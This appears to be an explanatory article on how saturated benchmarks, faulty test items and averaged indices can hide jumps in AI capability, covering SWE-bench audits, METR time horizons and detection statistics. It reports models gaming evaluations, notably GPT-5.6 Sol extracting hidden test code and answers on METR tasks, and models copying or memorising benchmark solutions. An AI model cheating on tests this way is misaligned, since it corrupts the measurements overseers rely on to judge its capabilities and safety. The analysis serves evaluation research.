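# How saturated tests and averaged scores can hide real jumps in AI capability

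## What a capability jump is and how a test can miss it

Researchers, companies and governments follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can now also write software and operate other programs. The score is usually the percentage of items that a system gets right, and a chart of the best score at each date serves as a record of how fast the field is moving. This record can be misleading because systems can improve far more than usual while the best score hardly moves.

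### The score and the capability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The problems matter mainly as a sample of the many that could have been written, and a sample can be unrepresentative. For example, the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good AIME score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

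Capability means what a system can do across that larger set. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it must be kept separate from the benchmark result, because the result can change for reasons unrelated to capability. A model may have seen the test items during training (contamination). The answer key may contain mistakes, or a developer may publish only its better results. Even changing the names of the people in an arithmetic problem can shift a score considerably.

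Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% offered any evidence of validity. Only 16% compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which readers need to tell a small rise from noise.

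Benchmark labels can also be misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank the same models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, the reasoning benchmarks should agree with one another more than with the knowledge benchmarks. In general they did not, and in some cases benchmarks that shared a score format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. Flat scores on a reasoning benchmark are therefore weak evidence that reasoning in particular has not improved.

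### Measuring a jump in time

A capability jump is a rise in what the best systems can do that exceeds what the earlier trend predicts. Percentage points are a bad unit for the excess because a point on one test has no fixed relation to a point on another. A better measure is how many months or years of progress at the usual rate the excess represents.

The credit for this yardstick goes to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search through the history of technology for abrupt advances. AI Impacts, a research group, undertook it to judge how likely such advances are in AI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure:

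1. Choose a metric and collect its record values over time.
2. Decide what the trend was before the new record, normally a straight line or an exponential, and take its average rate.
3. Divide the new progress by that rate, which turns it into years.
4. Subtract the years that really passed since the last record.

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden century's worth of progress counts as a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts records any discontinuity of ten years or more, and calls it "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation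 of it.

Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and ten events produced robust discontinuities of a century or more. These figures are roughly an upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program had none from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in image recognition had none when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition in 2012.

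A threshold of ten years is very coarse for language models, whose progress is better measured in months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on a common scale of capability and estimates that the frontier, the best performance of any model at a given date, rises by 0.55 units a year. If a new model beat the previous record by 0.55 units after three months, twelve months of progress would have come in three, a jump of nine months. The size of a jump is at least as uncertain as the trend used to measure it. Here the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, so the same model could represent a jump of anywhere from about seven to about twelve months.

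The frontier can rise above the old trend through a one-off step or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. A step leaves it a constant amount above the old line, while a faster rate opens a gap that starts at zero and keeps growing. If the rate goes from r to r′, the gap after a time t is (r′ − r) × t. Ho and colleagues find such an increase in April 2024, when their estimate of frontier progress goes from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Three months after an increase of that size, the frontier is only 0.08 units above the old line, which is less than three months of progress at the earlier rate. After two years the gap is 0.67 units, or nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate, and it can grow this large even if no single release stands out.

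A search for sudden steps can miss a change in the rate of progress. Around the time of the first jet-propelled vehicle, progress in land speed records went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet AI Impacts counts no ten-year discontinuity when it treats all the records as one linear trend. Often a step and a new rate arrive together. In 1987, the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the rate then went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. One surprising data point isn't enough to distinguish a step from a change of rate. By convention, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one discontinuity and adopts a faster one only after two in a row. If a forecaster keeps using the old trend, a nine-month step makes every later forecast nine months too late, while a doubled rate makes the error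 grow each year.

### From capability to score

Ho and colleagues connect the score to the capability behind it with an S-shaped relation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how sharply the score rises as capability passes difficulty, and it is lower when the items vary more in difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

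On a benchmark with D = 1 and α = 2, a model that improves from C = 1 to C = 1.5 goes from 50% to 73%, while one that improves from C = 3 to C = 3.5 goes from 98.2% to 99.3%. Both models improve by half a unit, which is about eleven months of frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, but the first gains 23 points and the second gains about one. The curve is just as flat at the bottom. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the top, OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

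The relation is a considerable simplification. Faulty items can keep the top of the curve below 100%, and guessing on a four-option test raises the bottom to about 25%. Ho and colleagues also concede that a single capability number can't fully describe models with different strengths. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than the relation predicts and worse on one that involves images. The relation is still good enough that Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them work, bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on it.

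Models with equal scores near the top of a test can still differ in capability, and the difference can show in how they reach the same right answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment that demonstrates this. The researchers classed an item as easy if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved it, and used the remaining, hard items to measure the capability of 16 newer models. They then kept only correct solutions to the easy items, so that accuracy carried no information about which model was better. A language model compared the full transcripts of these solutions two at a time. The researchers used its verdicts to predict capability on the hard items, with about a fifth of the error that came from assigning every newer model the average capability of its predecessors.

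The method was much less reliable when a new kind of system appeared. Judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. This makes the method less useful for detecting capability jumps, since new kinds of systems are a likely source of them.

### Four outcomes

Masking occurs when a real capability jump produces little or no visible change in the measure people are watching. It is one of four combinations of whether capability jumped and whether the score visibly changed.

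| | The score rises well above its trend | The score stays near its trend |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability jumped** | Real jump seen | Real jump masked |
| **Capability did not jump** | Apparent jump without a real one, for example because test items leaked into the training data | Neither a real jump nor an apparent one |

An observer sees only whether scores jumped and has to infer whether capability did. Flat scores are consistent with either no jump or a masked one, and a steep rise is consistent with either a real advance or leaked test questions. Accepting slighter evidence of a jump reduces misses but raises the false alarm rate, which is how often a detection rule reports a jump when none has happened. The same jump can also be obvious on one measure and masked on another.

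It comes about in three ways:

- **Ceiling.** The best models already score so near the top of a test that even a large improvement has few points left to gain.
- **Average.** An index combines many tests, and a leap on one of them shrinks when the others have not moved.
- **Coverage gap.** The new ability is one that no test in use measures.

A test is usually called saturated when the top scores are near its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) applies the term only when the top models' scores are statistically alike and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The second condition matters because leading models may also score alike at, say, 40%, due to noise or a shared weakness, and a later model could still score clearly higher on the same test.

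### Whether a jump depends on the quantity

A sceptic can object that there is no fact of the matter about whether a jump occurred, because the answer depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that nuclear weapons brought the equivalent of about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per kilogram. It finds no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence is weak. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of trend among the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead among those still standing. The assumed shape of the trend also matters. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Language model researchers have a similar dispute over "emergent" abilities that look sudden under one scoring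 rule and gradual under another.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a general reason for the objection. It suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. The group's own collection of trends loosely fits this idea. Metrics of a product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.3 for metrics closer to the product's purpose. But the collection had only 16 trends of the first kind and six of the second, and they were not a random sample. If the pattern holds, some alarming jumps will be in things that matter little.

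The objection shows that a claim about a jump is incomplete until it names a quantity. Some quantities are still better choices than others, because people want to know about jumps in order to decide something. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, makes this argument about world economic output, a popular and easily measured gauge of AI's impact. Someone who works to reduce the risks of AI needs to know when most of the chance to do so will be gone, which could be years before or after growth speeds up. He draws a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on the analogy, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A quantity that bears on the decision is more useful than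 a convenient one that doesn't, even if it takes work to define.

This makes the nuclear case much less paradoxical. A quarry owner buying explosives in 1946 cared about the cost per tonne of rock, which had barely changed. Someone defending a city against bombers cared about how much destruction a single aircraft could cause, which had increased enormously. The same applies to AI. A company that wants a model to do its bookkeeping needs to know the cost and the error rate on ordinary accounts. A security agency deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know the hardest attack it can complete, even if it succeeds only occasionally and at great expense. The agency can therefore be right to call a release a jump while the company is right to call it routine.

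However, researchers should choose the quantity before they see the data, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can find a jump somewhere. AI Impacts left out metrics of that sort. Its example is the amount of seltzer delivered each week to one researcher's street, over the period when her household discovered which grocery store sold it cheapest.

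## How a score ceiling compresses improvement

Every test measures capability over a limited range, so the same improvement raises the score less near the ceiling. Suppose a model's score follows the S-shaped curve σ(α(C − D)), where C is its capability, α = 1 and D = 0. A one-unit gain in capability takes the score from 50% to 73% if the model starts at C = 0, but only from 95.3% to 98.2% if it starts at C = 3.

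Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, so one unit is about 22 months of progress. If a single release gained a full unit three months after the last record, it would be about 19 months ahead of the trend. In the middle of the score range, that gain would add 23 points and be hard to miss. Near the top, it would add three points and look like a routine release.

### Points and noise

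The slope of the curve is α × s × (1 − s), where s is the score. With α = 1, the score rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit of capability when it is at 50%, fewer than five at 95% and about one at 99%.

Those few points also have to be distinguishable from chance variation. The items on a test are a sample of the items its makers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on a test with n items. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Researchers usually treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 times that standard error.

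| Capability | Score | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors, 100 items | Items needed to reach 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% to 73.1% | 23.1 | 3.5 | about 30 |
| 1 to 2 | 73.1% to 88.1% | 15.0 | 2.7 | about 50 |
| 2 to 3 | 88.1% to 95.3% | 7.2 | 1.9 | about 110 |
| 3 to 4 | 95.3% to 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.2 | about 280 |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% to 99.3% | 1.1 | 0.7 | about 730 |

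On 100 items, a tester would detect the gain from 0 to 1 about 93% of the time and the gain from 3 to 4 about 22% of the time. The item counts in the last column are too low for reliable detection, because a gain that averages exactly 1.96 standard errors will fall short of the threshold in half of all attempts.

A ceiling hides less of an improvement than the lost points suggest. Near the top of the range, the gain in points is about an eighth of what it is in the middle, but the standard error is smaller too, so the gain relative to the noise falls only to about a third. Someone who watches only the raw score will therefore miss jumps that a statistical comparison could detect. A paired comparison, which uses only the items that one model solved and the other did not, usually detects more, though it can't make up for a lack of hard items.

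### Perfect scores and zeros

Suppose a model answers all 100 items correctly. A model at C = 3.5 would do this about 5% of the time, one at C = 5 about half the time, and one at C = 10 almost always. A perfect score therefore makes a capability below about 3.5 implausible but sets no upper bound, and the best-fitting value is infinity. By contrast, a score of 50 out of 100 places the model between about −0.4 and 0.4.

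If a jump happens after the record has reached 100%, the record can't move at all, however large the jump.

The curve compresses gains at the bottom in the same way. A model that improves from C = −4 to C = −3 goes from 1.8% to 4.7%, again a gain of 2.9 points. A score of zero gives only an upper bound on capability.

Guessing makes a multiple-choice test much less sensitive near its floor than near its ceiling. With four options per item, the same improvement raises the score from 26.3% to 28.6%. Lucky guesses also add so much noise that, on 100 items, this 2.2-point gain is only a third of a standard error.

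### Ceilings below 100%

Many tests have faulty items on which correct answers are marked wrong, so nobody could score 100%, however capable. The highest attainable score is called the functional ceiling.

SWE-bench Verified shows how long such a ceiling can go unnoticed. The test has 500 repair tasks from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, three to each problem, to remove unfair ones. Progress was fast at first, but then the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

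OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix fails if it uses another name. Other tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem came from a code change that had fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one.

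About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would already have solved nearly every solvable problem.

If the ceiling were 100%, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% during the slow six months would correspond to a capability gain of 0.35 units on a curve with α = 1. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the same rise corresponds to a gain of 1.25 units, more than three times as much. The estimate is only illustrative, but it shows how a plateau on the chart could hide steady or even accelerating progress.

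A model could still score above 83.6%, because models have passed some of the faulty problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the software project's release notes, including a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with questions about the benchmark, and all three reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some tasks.

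Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise in the record. The record could therefore have risen that much through memory alone, while faulty tests hid real improvement in programming. Earlier models may also have solved some of these problems, so this doesn't prove that the rise came from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which software agents and engineers then examined separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew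 its recommendation.

Models can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means roughly 587 passes, but the benchmark has only 482 to 531 sound tasks, depending on who counted, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored more than about 73%.

Lax tests, which let incomplete fixes through, account for part of the surplus passes. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review. But even if models passed every task of this type, that would not explain all the surplus passes. Copying is another likely source. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had taken solutions from the projects' stored histories.

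Tests written by experts can contain errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected edition in June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, the research-level set, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

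Some of these errors may not have affected scores, so they lowered the ceiling by at most 42%. Correcting them creates a different risk, because models may score higher on the corrected test without having improved. If someone plots scores from both versions on one chart, they could mistake the effect of the corrections for a jump in capability.

### When the last points are random

Faulty test items do the most harm when scores are near the ceiling. While models still fail many sound items, differences on those items outweigh the effect of the faulty ones. Once the leading models solve nearly every sound item, their ranking depends on the faulty ones.

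Imagine a test with 90 sound items and ten faulty ones, on which a correct solution passes only if it matches an unstated requirement, such as the name of a function. Two equally capable models solve all 90 sound items, and each has a 30% chance of passing each faulty one. Both will average 93 points, but their scores on any given run will differ by two points or more nearly half the time. A real improvement from C = 3 to C = 4 adds only 2.9 points on a clean test, so it would look much the same as a lucky run.

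Repeating the run would average out this kind of luck, but not a lasting advantage from having seen the answers. A developer that tries many settings and publishes the best run also makes luck look like a gain. Each item matters more on a small test. Epoch reports Tier 4 scores on 41 private problems, so a single problem is worth 2.4 points.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examines how common the problem is. The researchers started with 190 benchmarks from large developers' technical reports, added widely cited ones, and kept those that met criteria such as regular use and up-to-date results. The final set had 60 text-based benchmarks between one and 114 months old.

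For each benchmark, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and calculated a saturation index:

- SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- S = exp(−R²)

SE is a standard error for the difference between the two scores, and R is that difference divided by SE. If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As their scores spread out, S falls towards 0. The researchers class saturation as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

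The formula divides by √n where the usual standard error divides by n. The researchers chose √n to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it treats a test of 100 items as if it had ten. Suppose the best model on a 100-item test scores 73.1% and the fifth best scores 50%. The index is 0.30, which counts as moderate saturation, even though the gap is 23 points. With the usual n, the index would be practically zero.

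When the researchers switched to the usual n, the benchmarks' ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring class. The study is therefore better evidence of the benchmarks' relative saturation than of its headline claim that "nearly half" are saturated.

The index also omits the second half of the study's definition of saturation, that the top scores must be near the ceiling. The researchers use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the index is high even when models cluster at a middling score. They call such a benchmark stagnated. It can still show a jump that a saturated benchmark would hide.

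The researchers also looked at which features protect a benchmark:

- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age, and several still separated the leading models after long use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older, which makes it hard to isolate the effect.
- **Private test sets.** Keeping the items secret made no detectable difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, though, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.
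- **Open-ended answers.** The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed choice of answers. This is a better-supported negative result, since both groups are fairly large and similar in age.
- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were on average 16 months younger, which explains most of the advantage.
- **Varied wording.** Benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from those without them.

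Age and size had the most consistent effects on saturation in a regression that included all the features. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the saturation index for the same gap in scores. Building larger tests is still sound advice because more items make small differences easier to see, though they don't help if every model can solve all of them.

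Some benchmarks may have a low ceiling even if they contain no mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that many tasks don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. It defines a reliability ceiling R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before seeing the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. In arithmetic, the prompt removes all of it, so the ceiling is 1. A medical question may leave out a test result that would settle the diagnosis, so more context would raise the ceiling. In creative writing, some of the uncertainty comes from readers' tastes, and no context removes it. Larger models or better training can't raise the ceiling, because a model can't extract information that the prompt lacks.

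Majumdar applied the saturation index to benchmarks of different types. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one showed high saturation. His theory predicts this pattern, but a temporary stall in writing ability would also produce it. If he is right, a writing test can stop registering improvement while scores still seem to have plenty of room to rise.

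### A scale measured in hours

One way to avoid the percentage scale is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. A horizon can grow from one hour to ten and then to a hundred, so it seems to have no ceiling.

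METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

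Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is 50%), and β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR also reads an 80% horizon from the same curve, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The equation has the same form as the relation between capability and score, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty.

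METR's time horizon also has the same weakness at the top. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. Running each of these six times adds less information than running six different tasks, because a model tends to either succeed consistently on a task or fail consistently. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third. Thirty attempts at five tasks can therefore provide little more information than five observations. If a model masters three of the five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 15% to 95%.

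Estimates became more uncertain as models approached this limit. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, was 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for that model.

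Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, the Opus 4.5 interval spans about eight months of progress and the Opus 4.6 interval about 15. The apparent jump was much smaller. Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which amounts to four months of progress in two. The interval is wide enough to support Lee's conclusion that the acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact, and a much larger jump could have gone undetected just as easily.

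METR reached the practical limit of the suite on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. It put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Like a perfect score, "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, so the model could be slightly better than Opus 4.6 or several times better.

Even the lower bound of METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on what counted as success. METR (2026) found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how these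 attempts were treated, and METR considered none of the values reliable.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress. Cheating can distort a score on any test, but it has more influence here because so few tasks determine the upper end of the curve. If a model cheats on two of the five longest tasks, counting those attempts as passes rather than failures raises the success rate in that range by 40 percentage points. METR judged from broader evidence that the model was not far above the existing state of the art, despite the 270-hour figure.

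In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR based its capability testing on five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but models remained weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

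Longer tasks raise the ceiling but don't remove it, and changing the suite can make new scores incomparable with those of older models. When METR (2026) introduced its previous suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier values. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, which is reassuring about the method, but a trend line requires enough models measured the same way on both sides of a suspected jump.

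### The loss of upper bounds

The ceiling matters most when a developer uses a test to show that a model is *not* dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted policies that call for stricter safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. To decide that a model doesn't need them, a developer needs an upper bound on what the model can do. A low score on a sufficiently hard test can provide one. A near-perfect score may be evidence that the model can do the tested tasks, but it doesn't show how much more the model can do.

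Even a low score gives an upper bound on a model's ability only if the testers draw out that ability in full and the failed items are solvable. On SWE-bench Verified, many failures were due more to flaws in the hidden tests than to the models' limits. A safety argument that relied on those failures would have set the upper bound too low.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the evaluations that Anthropic used to rule out the capabilities in the next tier of its safety policy, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. They said no. They may well have been right, but an outsider can't rerun their judgement like a test, and the researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

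Other substitutes have weaknesses too. A controlled study of how much a model helps people with a task addresses the real concern more directly, but it can take months, and a newer model may be out by then. Forecasters often lack inside information. Independent auditors with access to a company's records could supply it, but these audits are still new and depend on public trust in the auditors. If progress continues at its recent pace, it is plausible that by mid-2027 no benchmark written in 2026 or earlier will be hard enough to rule out dangerous capabilities.

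People can write harder tests, but these are increasingly expensive to build, and one that takes a year may be nearly saturated when it appears. Problems that nobody has solved are a better alternative. Open questions in mathematics have no answer key to leak and can be far harder than anything an examiner would set. Each can be used only once, since a published solution may end up in the training data of later models. Researchers can reduce this limitation by giving a fresh batch of questions to several generations of models at the same time.

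Unsolved theorems test only a small part of what matters. Proving one is a search under exact rules, somewhat like chess or Go, and a computer may excel at it long before it can run a project that involves other people. Failure to prove one is also limited evidence of what a model can't do elsewhere, since a model that can't settle an open question in geometry may still be able to break into a company's network. An upper bound on a feared capability has to come from tasks close to it, such as a realistic trial of the work or a long simulation of running a business, where a better player can always earn more.

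Even an ideal test would be reassuring only while the model lacked the dangerous capability, because an accurate test will detect the capability once the model has it. A developer that keeps looking for a test the model fails may eventually find one, but only because that test is faulty or measures something else.

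## How an average dilutes a jump in one field

Even a test with plenty of hard items left can fail to show a jump if people see its result only as part of an average. A composite index combines the results of many tests into one number. The simplest is a plain average of n tests, where a change of Δ points on one test moves the index by only Δ/n. This shrinkage is called dilution. A 40-point rise on one test adds four points to an index of ten tests, and less than one point to an index of fifty.

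Whether anyone would notice the remaining four points depends on how much the index moves anyway.

### One jump among ten tests

Suppose that scores on ten tests vary around their trends from one release to the next. Part of the variation is shared, because a release that is better than expected in general will score above trend on all ten. The rest is separate for each test. Let each part have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the trend) of 3 points. Independent parts combine through their squares:

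- standard deviation of one test: √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 points
- standard deviation of the index: √(3² + 3²/10) = 3.15 points

A 40-point jump on one test is 9.4 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. It raises the index by only four points, or 1.3 standard deviations, and chance alone produces a rise that large about one time in ten.

The shared variation accounts for most of the masking. Without it, the index would have a standard deviation of only 0.95 points, and the same four-point rise would be 4.2 standard deviations. Adding more tests hides the jump further, because averaging shrinks the jump's effect on the index but doesn't reduce the shared variation. With 50 tests, the jump is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

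An analyst can recover the signal by subtracting the index from each test score, which cancels the shared part. The test that jumped is now 36 points above its usual position relative to the index. The standard deviation of that difference is √(3² × 9/10) = 2.85 points, so the jump is 12.6 standard deviations, clearer than on the test alone. The subtraction matters more for smaller jumps. A 12-point jump is 2.8 standard deviations on its own test and 0.4 in the index, but 3.8 after the subtraction.

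Subtraction also erases any jump that lifts all ten tests equally, so the analyst still has to watch the index. It works only if a general improvement moves every test by the same number of points, which is false when some tests are near their ceilings. After subtraction, an ordinary good release would look like a fall on the saturated tests and a rise on the others. It is safer to estimate from past releases how much each test usually moves when the index moves by a point, and to subtract that amount for each point the index moved.

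### Sums and maxima

An average is good for detecting small changes across many tests, while the maximum, meaning the largest deviation on any single test, is good for detecting a large change in one. If k of n independent tests each rise by μ standard deviations, the average rises by kμ/√n of its own standard deviations. Whether the maximum reveals the change depends mainly on whether μ exceeds the largest deviation that chance would produce among the n tests, which is roughly √(2 ln n) when n is large.

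The table compares the two on 100 tests, with each rule set to give a false alarm 5% of the time.

| What happens | Chance that the sum detects it | Chance that the maximum detects it |
|---|---|---|
| One test rises by 5 standard deviations | 13% | 96% |
| Thirty tests rise by 1 standard deviation | 91% | 31% |

The maximum needs a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a single test, because it searches across 100 tests. Even so, it detects a change in one test much more easily than the sum does. The sum begins to fail when fewer than about √n of the n tests are affected, or ten out of 100.

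David Donoho and Jiashun Jin studied signals in that range, in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). Higher criticism is a statistic that asks, at every possible threshold, whether more tests exceed it than chance would explain. It starts from p-values. A test's p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a deviation at least as high as the one observed. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is the largest value of

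√n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

where i usually runs over the smaller half of the list. Suppose six tests out of 100 rise by 2.5 standard deviations. By chance, about 2.3 tests would exceed two standard deviations, and now about 6.3 do. That excess is 2.7 times the usual variation in the count, even if no single test is remarkable.

Donoho and Jin proved that, as n grows very large, higher criticism can detect essentially any such signal that the best possible method could. It requires no advance information about how many tests are affected or how strongly. The maximum does as well only when the number of affected tests is below about the fourth root of n.

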